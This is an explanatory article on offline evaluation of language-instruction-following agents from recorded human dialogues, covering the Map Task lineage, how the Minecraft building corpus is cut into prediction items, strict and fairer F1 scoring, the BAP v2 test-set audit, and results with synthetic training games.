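# Offline evaluation of instruction-following agents from recorded human-human dialogue

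## How a recorded conversation becomes a test

Offline evaluation of instruction-following agents tests them on conversations that two people have already had. The agents are programs, now usually built on large language models, that take instructions in ordinary language and act on them in a game, a simulated house or some other small world. Researchers record one person telling another how to carry out a task, stop the recording just before one of them acts or speaks, and ask a model to supply what comes next. They then compare its answer with what the person did or said. The test is easy to repeat and every model gets the same questions, but the people in the recording cannot respond to anything the model does.

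### Two people and a log

Most of these recordings follow a design that goes back to the Map Task, a collection of spoken dialogues from the early 1990s by the Human Communication Research Centre (HCRC) in Scotland. Two speakers sat across a desk, each with a map that the other could not see. Only the Instruction Giver's map had a route, and the pair had to reproduce it on the Instruction Follower's map by talking. The speakers knew that some landmarks differed between the maps, but had to find out which ones. The researchers wanted unscripted speech while still controlling what each speaker knew at the start.

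The design suits work on agents because it separates the instruction giver, who knows the goal and explains it, from the instruction follower, who acts. Later researchers kept this division but changed the task and usually the names of the roles. In *CoDraw* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2017), one player describes a clip-art scene and the other reconstructs it. *Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft* (Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier, 2019) uses a block-building video game, and *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (Suhr, Yan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a card-collecting game called CerealBar. *TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021) uses household chores in a simulator. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, 2021) uses the Playhouse, a virtual home full of toys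 and furniture. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Map Task, with a chat window and a drawing tool in place of speech and paper.

| Corpus | Instruction giver | Instruction follower | Who can do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCRC Map Task | Instruction Giver | Instruction Follower | Both talk; the follower draws |
| CoDraw | Teller | Drawer | Both write; the giver cannot see the canvas |
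| Minecraft | Architect | Builder | Both write; only the follower moves blocks |
| CerealBar | Leader | Follower | Only the giver writes; both collect cards |
| TEACh | Commander | Follower | Both write; only the follower handles objects |
| Playhouse | Setter | Solver | Both write; the follower does tasks and answers questions |
| ALMANAC | Guide | Follower | Both write; only the follower draws |

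In the computer versions, software logs messages and actions in order. For Minecraft, Narayan-Chen and colleagues saved a snapshot whenever the Builder picked up or put down a block and whenever either player sent a message. Padmakumar and colleagues stored the starting state of the simulated home, every action and the final state, so anyone can replay a session. From such a log, a researcher can reconstruct what had been said and where everything was at any moment in the session.

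### Cutting the log into items

An invented example shows how the cutting works. A giver has a photograph of a shelf with jars on it. A follower has a box of red and blue jars and an empty shelf with five places, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. In their six-turn session, the giver asks for a red jar at the left end (turn 1), and the follower puts one in place 1 (turn 2). The giver asks for two blue jars to the right of it (turn 3). The follower asks whether to leave a gap (turn 4), the giver says no (turn 5), and the follower puts blue jars in places 2 and 3 (turn 6).

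The follower made three moves here, two with jars and one in words. Each of them can become an item, meaning a single test question:

| Cut at | History | World state | New dialogue | Reference move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | None | Empty shelf | Turn 1 | Red jar in place 1 |
| Turn 4 | Turns 1–2 | Red jar in place 1 | Turn 3 | A question about the gap |
| Turn 6 | Turns 1–2 | Red jar in place 1 | Turns 3–5 | Blue jars in places 2 and 3 |

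The model receives the history up to the follower's last action, the world state at that point, and the new dialogue, which is whatever the two people have said since. The model's move is then compared with the reference move, which is what the human follower did next.

*BAP v2* (Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an item in the Minecraft version as a tuple (H<sup>t−1</sup>, S<sup>t−1</sup>, B<sup>t</sup>, D<sup>t</sup>, A<sup>t</sup>, S<sup>t</sup>): the game history, the structure built so far, the Builder's position and orientation, the new dialogue, the human's action sequence, and the resulting structure. The Builder's position and orientation are recorded separately because an instruction such as "to your left" depends on both.

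What the test covers depends on where the researcher cuts the conversation. Jayannavar and colleagues cut only where the Builder placed or removed blocks. Under that rule, the shelf session yields two items, and the question at turn 4 becomes part of the dialogue leading up to turn 6, so the test doesn't check whether the model would have asked it. A researcher studying the instruction giver could instead cut at turns 1, 3 and 5 and have the model write the next instruction.

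Whichever rule a researcher picks, every item starts from the recorded dialogue and the human's earlier actions, not the model's. If a model wrongly puts the red jar at the right end at turn 2, the mistake does not carry forward, because the input at turn 6 shows the red jar in place 1, where the human put it. That input also includes the answer to the human's question about the gap, which the model might never have asked.

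### Three ways to mark an answer

The strictest way to mark an answer is to compare the model's move with the human's. In the shelf example, the model must put the same colour of jar in the same place and, in the strictest version, in the same order. Messages are harder to compare because people can express roughly the same meaning in many ways, and Kim and colleagues objected for this reason to judging a system by how well it mimics particular human utterances. Chen and colleagues therefore score a predicted message numerically by how close its meaning is to the original's. They also check, much more coarsely, whether the model picked the right type of action, such as sending a message or drawing.

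State-based scoring depends only on the result of a model's actions. A model that fills place 3 before place 2 gets full marks because it leaves the same shelf as the human. In TEACh, Padmakumar and colleagues compare the changes an agent has made to the simulated home with the changes the human made. The Map Task researchers scored pairs of human speakers by result before these agents existed. They laid a transparent sheet with a grid of one-centimetre squares over the follower's map and counted the squares between the two routes.

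These two examples use different answer keys. The Map Task score compares the follower's drawing with the giver's route, which is the true goal. A test item from the middle of a session usually has to use the human follower's result as its key, because the giver has described only part of the goal by then. If the human follower misunderstood the instruction, the key contains that mistake, and a model that interpreted the instruction correctly scores lower.

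People can also do the marking. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), the DeepMind team replayed the opening of a recorded scene, let the agent take over, and had human annotators watch the video and mark success or failure. This helps where an instruction allows several good responses. If the giver had asked for "some blue jars" and the human had set out two, a model that set out three would fail on both the move and the state, but someone watching would probably accept it. However, the test then needs human labour again, and annotators sometimes mark wrongly.

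### Precision, recall and F1

A move often contains several actions, so an answer can be partly right. Researchers usually measure this with precision, the share of the model's actions that are right, and recall, the share of the human's actions that the model produced.

Suppose that at turn 6 the model puts blue jars in places 2, 3 and 4. The human filled places 2 and 3. Two of the model's three actions are right, which gives a precision of 2/3, and it has reproduced both of the human's actions, which gives a recall of 1. The F1 score combines the two fractions as their harmonic mean:

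F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a model gains little by doing everything or almost nothing. A model that put blue jars in all four free places would score 0.67, as would a model that placed only one jar, correctly. Plain accuracy over all possible actions would be much more lenient. Four free places and two colours allow eight placements, of which the human made two, so a model that did nothing would be right about the other six.

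F1 gives no credit for an action in the wrong location. A model that puts its two blue jars in places 4 and 5 has the right number and colour but scores zero, the same as a model that took the red jar away. To score a whole test, Jayannavar and colleagues pool the actions from all items before calculating F1, which is called micro-averaging. An item with ten actions therefore counts more than an item with one.

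### Why researchers work offline

The alternative is interactive evaluation, in which a person works with the agent in real time and judges it. Few people in the field dispute that this gives better evidence. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, the DeepMind team called human evaluation of an agent's interactions the metric it ultimately cared about.

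A year later, the team described the practical problems with live evaluation in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*. Live sessions run at human speed and need a supply of participants. Participants decide what to ask for, so two agents never face quite the same test. Scores vary between participants, and between sessions with the same participant. People also tend to give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, which makes it hard to compare the scores of weaker and stronger agents.

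Recorded items test each new model on the same words and the same shelf, and another laboratory can repeat the test years later. Padmakumar and colleagues spent $105,000 on 4,365 recorded sessions, or about $24 each. They paid this once, whereas a live test costs money for every model. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across agent testing, offline tests are cheaper and simpler to run but generally give a less accurate picture of how a system performs.

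In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) call a setting interactive only when what the system meets next depends at least partly on what it did before, and when that dependence matters for the evaluation. By this standard, a dialogue with its later prompts fixed in advance is sequential but not interactive, however long it is. The test with three shelf items is therefore not interactive, even if the model works through all three. There are mixed cases, such as TEACh. Its simulator responds to each action, so an agent that moves a pot will find it in the new place, but the human Commander's words stay as recorded.

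### Behaviour cloning, and the assumption behind the score

The same recordings can also train an agent through behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on human demonstrations. The model is given a situation, predicts an action, and is corrected towards what the person did. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) lists behaviour cloning as the earliest approach to learning by imitation. The penalty for one step is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the human's action. The penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. Training lowers the total penalty over all the recorded steps.

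An offline item that scores how well a model matches the human's move tests the same ability that behaviour cloning trains, but on sessions the model has not seen. This is true even for a general-purpose language model that never trained on the corpus, because the answer key is still what one person did. Both training and testing therefore depend on the quality of the human's behaviour. Behaviour cloning assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), but volunteers in a building game do not always do so. Narayan-Chen and colleagues saw many Builders carry out instructions in plainly roundabout ways.

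Treating the score as a sign of usefulness also assumes that an agent that predicts a human follower well will be a good follower itself. This assumption has some merit. To get turn 6 right, a model has to work out what "to the right of it" refers to and connect the answer about the gap with the earlier request, and a live follower needs both abilities. Researchers who build such tests tend to state the link cautiously. Jayannavar and colleagues call single-turn prediction an important first step towards an agent that can complete a whole game with a person, and Chen and colleagues describe next-action prediction as a diagnostic rather than their end goal.

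The assumption is weakest where the agent's own behaviour affects what happens next. If a live follower puts the red jar at the wrong end, the giver will correct it, and the follower must then interpret a correction that isn't in the recording. It may also have to decide when to speak. In 2019, Narayan-Chen and colleagues raised both points about the giver, noting that a fully interactive Architect would need to decide when to speak and might face much noisier dialogue histories than the ones in their logs.

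## Minecraft: cutting building games into prediction items

The Minecraft test works like the shelf example, with coloured blocks in place of jars. It uses games that Narayan-Chen and colleagues recorded and published in 2019 as the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. Other groups have since added to the corpus. For *MDC-R* (Madge, Camilleri and colleagues, 2025), two linguists marked which blocks the players were referring to in about 100 of the games.

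### The building game

The Architect sees a target structure made of coloured blocks and has to get the Builder, who cannot see it, to make a copy. The Builder has 120 blocks, twenty in each of six colours, and a building area 11 cells wide, 11 deep and 9 high. The Architect can move around and watch but cannot touch the blocks. Both players can type at any time, so messages often arrive while the Builder is working. The game ends when the copy matches the target, though the copy can stand anywhere in the building area and face any direction.

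Forty student volunteers played 509 games, building 150 different structures of 6 to 68 blocks. The average game took 8.55 minutes and contained about 50 block moves and 31 messages, nearly three quarters of them from the Architect. The players could not see coordinates, so they described places relative to other blocks or the Builder's point of view, which sometimes led to mistakes. In one game quoted by Madge and colleagues, the Architect sent the Builder to the right side of a yellow triangle, the Builder asked "my right?", and the Architect apologised and changed it to the left. Architects also named shapes, and one described part of a structure as "either a chicken or a gun turret".

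In Minecraft, a new block has to touch the ground or another block, but it stays in the air if the Builder later removes its support. To make a floating block, the Builder therefore places a temporary support, attaches the block and removes the support. Floating blocks appear in 53.6% of the target structures, which affects how researchers can score a Builder's moves.

### From a game to an item

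*Learning to execute instructions in a Minecraft dialogue* (Jayannavar, Narayan-Chen and Hockenmaier, 2020), from the same group, turned the games into a test called Builder Action Prediction for models that play the Builder. It treats a game as alternating stretches of talking and building, and each stretch of building gives one item. The stretch ends as soon as somebody sends a message. The Builder's moves in that stretch together form the reference move, and the structure they leave is the starting point for the next item.

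Jayannavar and colleagues show the opening of a real game that produces three items. The Builder puts down one block as asked. The Architect gives a second instruction, then interrupts with further details after the Builder has placed one more block. The Builder then places and removes several blocks to finish a V shape.

| Item | Structure before | New dialogue | Reference move | Structure after |
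|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty area | Opening messages | Place one block | One block |
| 2 | One block | Second instruction | Place one block | Two blocks |
| 3 | Two blocks | The interruption | Several placements and removals | A V shape |

Each action has a type (place or remove), a colour and a cell. The building area has 11 × 9 × 11 = 1,089 cells. In each cell, a Builder could place a block of any of six colours or remove the existing block, which makes seven actions per cell and 7,623 in all. Most are impossible at any given moment, because a cell is already full or has nothing next to it. A model must also predict how many actions to take. Human sequences in the development set average 4.3 actions, with a standard deviation of 4.5.

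The training set has 3,709 items, the development set 1,331 and the test set 1,616. The test items come from 137 games, about twelve per game. Narayan-Chen and colleagues divided the games by target structure, so no test structure appears in the other two sets. A model therefore cannot do well by memorising how an earlier pair built the same structure, although it may have seen similar parts, such as columns and squares.

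### What the cut leaves out

Any message ends an item, so the reference move is sometimes only the beginning of what the instruction asked for. In item 2 above, the reference move is a single block because the Architect interrupted. A model that correctly guessed the rest of the shape and kept building would lose precision.

The Builder's questions have the same effect. In an example from Jayannavar and colleagues, the Architect asks for a diagonal staircase with four steps. The Builder puts down a red block, asks whether the orientation is right, and puts down another before getting an answer. The Architect then explains which way the staircase should point, and the Builder picks up two red blocks and puts one down. This exchange makes three items. The reference move for the first is one red block, so a model that built all four steps at once, with one block for each, would have a precision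 of at most 1/4 and an F1 score of at most 0.4. The two blocks the Builder picked up were probably the two just placed, in which case the answer keys for the first two items consist of moves the Builder soon took back.

Chaturvedi, Thompson and Asher (2024), in *Nebula*, object to this way of dividing up a game. They argue that a Builder who stops to ask "there?" and then carries on is still following the same instruction, but the test treats the building before and after the question as separate answers. Builders also start building before the Architect has finished explaining.

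The test also leaves out the Builder's walking and turning. Builders can reach the same cell from many positions, so Jayannavar and colleagues consider movement secondary to getting the blocks right. The model still receives the human Builder's viewpoint as input. A live Builder who walked to the other side of the structure would change what the Architect had to mean by "left", but a model in the test never has to deal with the results of its own walking.

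The Builder's messages never serve as reference moves, so a model doesn't have to choose between acting and speaking. Builders sent 8.2 messages per game on average. They asked questions such as "is it flat?", reported that they had run out of red blocks, and told Architects they could give more than one direction at a time. In 2020, Jayannavar and colleagues deferred the choice of when to speak, and other researchers have since studied it separately. The Architect's messages supply the items for a different test, in which the model writes the instructions.

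### Net actions

To compare a model's moves with the human's, Jayannavar and colleagues first reduce each sequence to its net actions by removing every action that the Builder undid within it, along with the action that undid it. For example, if a sequence includes both placing a red block in a cell and removing a red block from that cell, they remove both actions. They also ignore the order of the remaining actions and treat them as a set.

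A training item reproduced by Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation for Situated Action Generation*, shows why this helps. The Architect asks for a row of four purple bricks one layer above the ground. With cells written as (x, y, z), where y is the height, the Builder makes six moves:

1. Place purple at (1, 1, 1), on the ground.
2. Place purple at (1, 2, 1), on top of it.
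3. Remove purple from (1, 1, 1).
4. Place purple at (0, 2, 1).
5. Place purple at (−1, 2, 1).
6. Place purple at (−2, 2, 1).

Moves 1 and 3 cancel out, leaving four net actions, one for each brick in the floating row. A model could use an orange support, or put the support under the other end of the row, and still match the human's net actions completely. Human Builders also misplace blocks and immediately remove them, and these slips cancel out in the same way.

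The number of net actions also measures the distance between two structures. If a sequence A turns structure S into S′, then Δ(S, S′) = |A<sup>net</sup>|. Two sequences that start from the same structure have the same net actions exactly when they end with the same structure. The scoring is therefore state-based, even though the prediction is a sequence of actions.

Cancelling placements against removals can also leave an item with no actions to match. In another training item in the paper by Kranti and colleagues, the Architect asks for two parallel lines of purple bricks, and the Builder places one brick and picks it up again before the next message. The set of net actions is empty, so a model that started building the lines as asked would be scored as wrong.

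### Strict F1

A predicted action counts as correct only if the human's net actions include one of the same type and colour in the same cell. Jayannavar and colleagues then calculate precision, recall and F1 on the net actions, as for the shelf, and call the result strict F1.

Suppose the area is empty and the Architect asks for a row of three red blocks. The human puts them at (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0). The model starts in the same cell but builds the row at a right angle, at (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 2). Only the first block matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1/3. Yet the model did what the Architect asked, and the direction of the row would not have mattered in the game, since the finished structure can face any way.

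Micro-averaging changes the result when items differ in length. If the model got a second item right by placing a single block, two of its four actions across both items would be correct, and the human would also have four actions. The pooled F1 would be 0.5, whereas the average of the two items' F1 scores would be 0.67.

Jayannavar and colleagues considered using the distance between the model's structure and the human's, but found that it would favour models that place fewer blocks. If the human places one block and the model places it one cell away, the structures differ in two cells, whereas they differ in only one if the model places nothing. Under F1, both answers score zero.

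They also acknowledged that strict F1 is harsh. An instruction to put a red block on the ground next to a blue one can have four correct answers, but only the one the human chose gets credit. In one game, the Architect asked for two green blocks on the floor "towards the middle", and their model put them in a reasonable place but not in the exact cells the human had used. In another game, strict F1 rightly penalized the model for building the same shape as the human in a different orientation. The Architect had said to build towards the middle of the board, and if the model had continued in its own direction, the finished structure would not have fitted inside the building area.

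For these reasons, Jayannavar and colleagues describe the score as a lower bound on how well a model performs. This is mostly right, but a model that repeats a human Builder's mistake gets credit for it. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that vague instructions also limit how high the score can go, since even a perfect Builder would sometimes choose a different corner from the human. None of the studies from 2020 and 2024 reports a second human Builder's score on the same items, so that limit is hard to estimate. The trial annotations by Madge and colleagues suggest that exact matching is difficult for people too. When two experienced annotators marked which blocks the players meant in five games, their agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They often disagreed over slightly different sets of blocks. In 2025, Jayannavar and colleagues cleaned the test set and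 relaxed the scoring for some items.

### Scores under the original scoring

The table gives F1 scores on the original test set, multiplied by 100. The language models date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old.

| Study | Model | Set-up | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayannavar and colleagues, 2020 | Basic recurrent network | Trained on the corpus; sees little of the dialogue | 11.8 |
| Jayannavar and colleagues, 2020 | Full recurrent network | Trained on the corpus and altered copies of it | 21.2 |
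| Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuned; sees the whole game so far | 32.6 |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-13B | Fine-tuned; sees the whole game so far | 33.8 |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-3-8B (Nebula) | Fine-tuned; sees the whole game so far | 39.2 |
| Kranti and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-3-8B | Prompted with three examples | 18 |
| Kranti and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-3-8B | Fine-tuned on pairs of instructions and code | 19 |
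| Kranti and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-3-70B | Prompted with three examples | 33 |
| Kranti and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 (version o) | Prompted with three examples | 39.0 |

The 2020 model uses a recurrent neural network to process the dialogue word by word and a convolutional one to process the grid of cells. It predicts one action, updates the grid, and repeats until it predicts a stop signal or reaches ten actions. Its mistakes can therefore accumulate within an item.

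To help with words like "left", Jayannavar and colleagues gave the network each cell's position as seen by the Builder:

(x′, y′, z′) = P · Y · (x − x<sub>B</sub>, y − y<sub>B</sub>, z − z<sub>B</sub>)

Subtracting the Builder's position (x<sub>B</sub>, y<sub>B</sub>, z<sub>B</sub>) moves the origin to where the Builder stands. The matrices Y and P then rotate the space to match how far the Builder has turned sideways and is looking up or down. The researchers also marked the cells affected by the last five actions, and made extra training data by swapping words for synonyms, exchanging colours and rotating whole games. Showing the basic network more of the dialogue and the Builder's last moves raised its score from 11.8 to 14.6, and marking recent actions raised it to 19.7. The viewpoint coordinates helped only when the extra training data was also used, and the score then reached 21.2.

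Fewer than 1% of the network's sequences contained an impossible action, so it had learned where blocks can physically go. It usually chose the right colour and roughly the right area, but often missed the exact cell. It also stopped too soon, after 2.66 actions on average.

Chaturvedi and colleagues built Nebula by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, Meta's open-weight language model with eight billion parameters. They made three passes over the training set using QLoRA, which compresses the model and trains only a small set of added weights. Nebula takes as input the entire conversation and every block move up to the cut, and outputs moves as lines of text such as "place orange 1 3 0".

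Part of the improvement came from giving the model more of the game. Chaturvedi and colleagues trained another version on only the dialogue for the current instruction, including any questions and corrections, and a description of the structure at the start of that dialogue. It scored 38.0. In 254 test items, this stretch contained more than the context window used in 2020. On those items, the model scored 34.9 with the longer context and 31.1 with the 2020 window.

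Kranti and colleagues used GPT-4 without training it. For each test item, they searched the training set for the three most similar instructions and put them in the prompt, together with the human Builders' moves written as code. GPT-4 then wrote code for the new instruction. Using GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B through their providers cost $12 in total. The published prompt describes the grid and the blocks but has no field for the Builder's viewpoint, and the models failed on phrases such as "behind you". About three quarters of the test utterances contained a spatial word such as "left" or "top", and GPT-4 produced correct code for only 26% of them. GPT-4 was correct on 18% of the utterances that named a shape or an everyday object.

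Nebula and GPT-4 have nearly equal scores, but the two studies may have calculated F1 differently. Kranti and colleagues say they followed the 2020 scoring, but they also report that 23.3% of turns contained a block that the Builder placed and then removed, and that these pairs lowered the models' scores. The 2020 scoring uses net actions, which should have cancelled these pairs out. The results for fine-tuned Llama-3-8B differ much more, at 39.2 in one study and 19 in the other. The most obvious difference between the studies is the amount of context, but the training settings also differed.

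Chaturvedi and colleagues also tested Nebula, which had an F1 score of 39, on 1,368 simple instructions such as "Build a 3×3 red square", using programs that accept any correct answer. It built the right shape 73% of the time. It got every tower right, but only 59% of squares and none of the diamonds. When an instruction also named a place, Nebula put a correct shape there only 38% of the time, even though any of the four corners counted as "a corner". When a second set of instructions asked for a block that didn't touch an existing structure, Nebula placed it correctly in 7.5% of cases.

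They then trained Nebula further on some of these instructions and tested it on the rest. It now built the right shape 87% of the time and succeeded in 97.8% of the "not touching" cases. On the human games, its F1 score was 39.1, almost the same as before. Diamonds are rare in the corpus, so the human games may seldom have required some of the new skills. But a Builder that can make a square on request is more useful to a live Architect, and the F1 score against recorded Builders did not show this improvement.

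## Minecraft revisited: removing unfair items and rescoring

Strict F1 counts only the recorded move as correct, even where the Architect's instruction was vague or the Builder misunderstood it. Jayannavar and colleagues had all 1,616 test items checked by hand to find out how many this affects. They removed or repaired the faulty ones and published the result in 2025 as BAP v2, along with a more lenient version of F1 and several new scores. Their unchanged 2020 network scored 27.3 on the revised test, up from about 21.

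### Checking the answer key

For each item, annotators first decided whether the context was clear, meaning that the dialogue and existing blocks showed what to build next and where. If the building area was empty, they could also mark an instruction as clear but with several correct positions or orientations. When the context was clear, they then decided whether the human Builder's structure was correct.

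One of the paper's authors trained ten computer science students to do most of the annotation. Two students judged each item that started with blocks on the board, and the author settled their disagreements. The author alone annotated the empty-board items, which were fewer and easier. The annotators went through each game from the start so that later events would not influence how they judged earlier instructions. The paper does not report how often the two students disagreed, so it is hard to tell how consistently clear instructions could be separated from unclear ones.

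The most common fault was an unclear context. Some Builders moved blocks without a new instruction from the Architect. Others started before they knew enough, for example when the Architect asked for a rectangle "to the right of that" without giving its size or colour. The reference move is then partly a guess, and a model can match it only by making the same guess.

Other items had a clear instruction but a wrong structure, because the Builder had made a mistake or a message had interrupted the work. If the Builder produced a correct structure soon afterwards, Jayannavar and colleagues could repair the earlier item by using the later structure as its answer key too. In one example, the Architect asked for two red bricks to the right of the top of "that column", then had to explain that this meant "the column of red bricks", and the Builder replied "oh okay". After the repair, a model has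 to place the bricks correctly from the original request, which the human Builder apparently did not do.

The third fault affects the opening moves of a game. An Architect may ask for a red block on the ground without saying where, because there is nothing to refer to yet and the game accepts the finished structure anywhere in the building area. Two Builders can put the same shape in different places and both be correct.

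| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Original test set | 1,616 |
| Removed: unclear context | 418 |
| Removed: wrong structure, no repair possible | 43 |
| Revised test set | 1,155 |
| – of these, with a repaired answer key | 149 |
| – of these, with several correct answers | 84 |

Altogether, 610 of the original items (38%) had an unclear context or a wrong answer key.

### The cost of removing unclear items

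The revised test better measures how well a model carries out clear instructions, but it covers less of the Builder's job. The 418 unclear items average about three per game. In many of them, a good partner would ask a question or wait for the Architect to finish. The items exist because the human Builders went ahead anyway.

Neither version of the test rewards asking or waiting. On the original test, a model that did nothing in response to an unclear instruction usually got a recall of zero for that item, and the revised test has no such items. A model that starts building after every half-finished instruction can therefore score as well as one that asks when it should, though a live Architect would find it much harder to work with. The annotators' labels could be used to test separately whether a model recognises unclear instructions, but Jayannavar and colleagues used them only to clean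 the test set.

The audit covered only the test games. The training games still contain unclear instructions and mistaken moves, so a model trained on them still learns to build before it has enough information.

Some unfair items may also have survived. When there were already blocks on the board, annotators had no way to mark an instruction as clear but with several correct answers. Jayannavar and colleagues argue that the existing blocks and the Builder's position nearly always narrow a clear instruction down to one answer. But their example from 2020, placing a red block on the ground next to a blue one, can have four correct answers. An annotator would have to mark that item as unclear, which removes it, or as having one answer, which means it is still scored with strict F1.

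### Fairer F1 and four narrower scores

For the 84 items with several correct answers, Jayannavar and colleagues align the model's structure with the human's before comparing the two. They shift it horizontally and turn it in steps of 90 degrees, keeping it inside the building area, and look for the alignment that leaves the fewest differences:

A* = arg min<sub>A</sub> Δ(A(S<sub>M</sub>), S<sub>H</sub>)

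Here S<sub>M</sub> is the model's structure, S<sub>H</sub> is the human's, and Δ is the distance between them in net actions. They apply the best alignment, A*, to the model's actions and then calculate F1 as before. The other 1,071 items keep strict F1. They call the combined score fairer F1.

They also introduced four scores that each ignore part of an action. The table shows these scores for the row of three red blocks from the previous section. The model started the row in the same cell as the human but built it at a right angle to the human's. Both rows are correct unless the Architect had specified the position and direction, in which case only the human's is.

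| Score | What has to match | Position and direction specified | Position and direction left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict F1 | Type, colour and cell | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fairer F1 | The same, after alignment if several answers are correct | 1/3 | 1 |
| Type | Number of placements and removals | 1 | 1 |
| Colour | Number of placements and removals in each colour | 1 | 1 |
| Location | Cell, whatever the colour | 1/3 | 1 |
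| Shape | Type, colour and relative position, after alignment on every item | 1 | 1 |

When the Architect had specified the direction, the new scores help to show that the model built the right thing but turned it the wrong way. Type and colour are easy to get right, however, since a model that scattered three red blocks at random would also get full marks for both. The shape score is stricter than its name suggests, because a perfect row of blue blocks would get zero.

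### Scores on the revised test

Llama-CRAFTS and Nebula are both fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. Jayannavar and colleagues built Llama-CRAFTS. They also retrained Nebula using Chaturvedi and colleagues' published method. All scores are multiplied by 100.

| Model | Type | Colour | Location | Shape | Fairer F1 | Fairer F1, empty board | Fairer F1, blocks on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
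| Recurrent network (2020) | 65.2 | 62.4 | 27.7 | 36.3 | 27.3 | 53.2 | 24.2 |
| Nebula (2024) | 80.4 | 79.2 | 47.7 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 74.2 | 43.5 |
| Llama-CRAFTS (2025) | 82.4 | 81.2 | 53.8 | 62.4 | 53.0 | 80.3 | 49.4 |

Nebula had scored 39.2 on the original test, so the revision alone raised the 2020 network's score by about six points and Nebula's by about eight. These increases are at least as large as the gap between Nebula and Llama-CRAFTS, so scores from the two versions of the test can't be compared. Jayannavar and colleagues did not rescore GPT-4.

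They also do not separate the effect of the cleaner items from the effect of fairer F1. The 2020 network scored 24.2 on items with blocks already on the board, where fairer F1 is the same as strict F1, so the cleaner items probably account for some of the rise.

For every model, the location score is far below the type and colour scores and almost equal to fairer F1. This means that when a model picks the right cell, it nearly always gets the colour and type right too. The shape score is higher than the location score, so some wrong answers contain the right arrangement of blocks in the wrong place or facing the wrong way.

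Items on an empty board are generally easier, and Jayannavar and colleagues treat them as a check of basic competence. They point out that errors at the start of a live game could cascade through the rest of it. Llama-CRAFTS reached only 80.3 on these items. The paper gives no human score for comparison, and its annotators only judged the recorded moves and did not build anything. A second human Builder should do much better on the revised test than on the original, since every remaining item has a clear instruction and a correct answer.

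### Simpler instructions, lower scores

Because the models were weakest on location, Jayannavar and colleagues wrote programs that generate practice games by playing both Architect and Builder. In each turn, the program chooses the blocks the Architect will ask for and an existing block as a reference point. It then places the Builder with a clear view of the reference block, facing roughly towards it, and fills in a template to produce an instruction such as "put a yellow block behind the orange one".

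The program chooses a horizontal direction word by converting the positions of both blocks to the Builder's viewpoint. It uses "left" or "right" if the blocks are further apart sideways than front to back, and "in front of" or "behind" otherwise. Occasionally the simulated Architect leaves out a detail such as the colour, and the simulated Builder asks for it. The Builder then places the blocks, along with any temporary supports.

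The programs produced three sets of games:

- In the random set, the Architect asks for one block at a time, and the result has no particular shape.
- In the block-by-block set, the structure consists of shapes such as rows and diagonals, but the Architect describes only one block or a few blocks at a time.
- In the whole-shape set, the Architect asks for an entire row, diagonal or flat rectangle in one instruction.

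The instructions are always clear by the time the Builder acts, and the Builder never makes a mistake. All three sets are simpler than the human games. Even so, both the 2020 network and Nebula, which had trained only on human games, scored lower on the random and whole-shape sets than on the human games.

| Model | Training games | Input includes Builder's position | Block by block | Whole shapes | Random | Human |
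|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Human | Yes | 35.2 | 19.1 | 12.4 | 27.3 |
| Recurrent network | Human and synthetic | Yes | 83.4 | 68.8 | 63.6 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3-8B (Nebula) | Human | No | 49.5 | 31.9 | 33.3 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Human and synthetic | No | 75.5 | 54.9 | 43.8 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Human | Yes | 49.7 | 32.2 | 32.0 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Human and synthetic | Yes | 93.4 | 84.9 | 82.3 | 52.5 |
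| Llama-CRAFTS | Human and synthetic | Yes, plus a list of current blocks | 92.3 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 53.0 |

Nebula's scores may be low because its input omits the Builder's position and orientation, which often makes "left" ambiguous. Jayannavar and colleagues tested this by adding a line of text with the Builder's coordinates and the angle it had turned. This made almost no difference when the model was trained only on human games. Adding the synthetic games to the training data, without the Builder's position, helped on the simple instructions but raised the score on human games by less than a point. With both changes, the score on random blocks rose from 33.3 to 82.3 and the score on human games from 47.0 to 52.5.

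The model had evidently not learned from the human games to use the Builder's viewpoint, even when the input included it. A model could therefore match recorded Builders fairly well by this test's standards while often failing to put a single block behind another. A live Architect who gave short, plain instructions would soon notice the problem. The synthetic games may have been harder for the model partly because their wording and random structures differ from what people produce, but a new human partner would also use unfamiliar wording and structures.

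Training on synthetic games did not replace training on human dialogue. Versions of the recurrent network trained only on one synthetic set scored between 64 and 84 on new games of the same kind, but between 6 and 9 on the human games.

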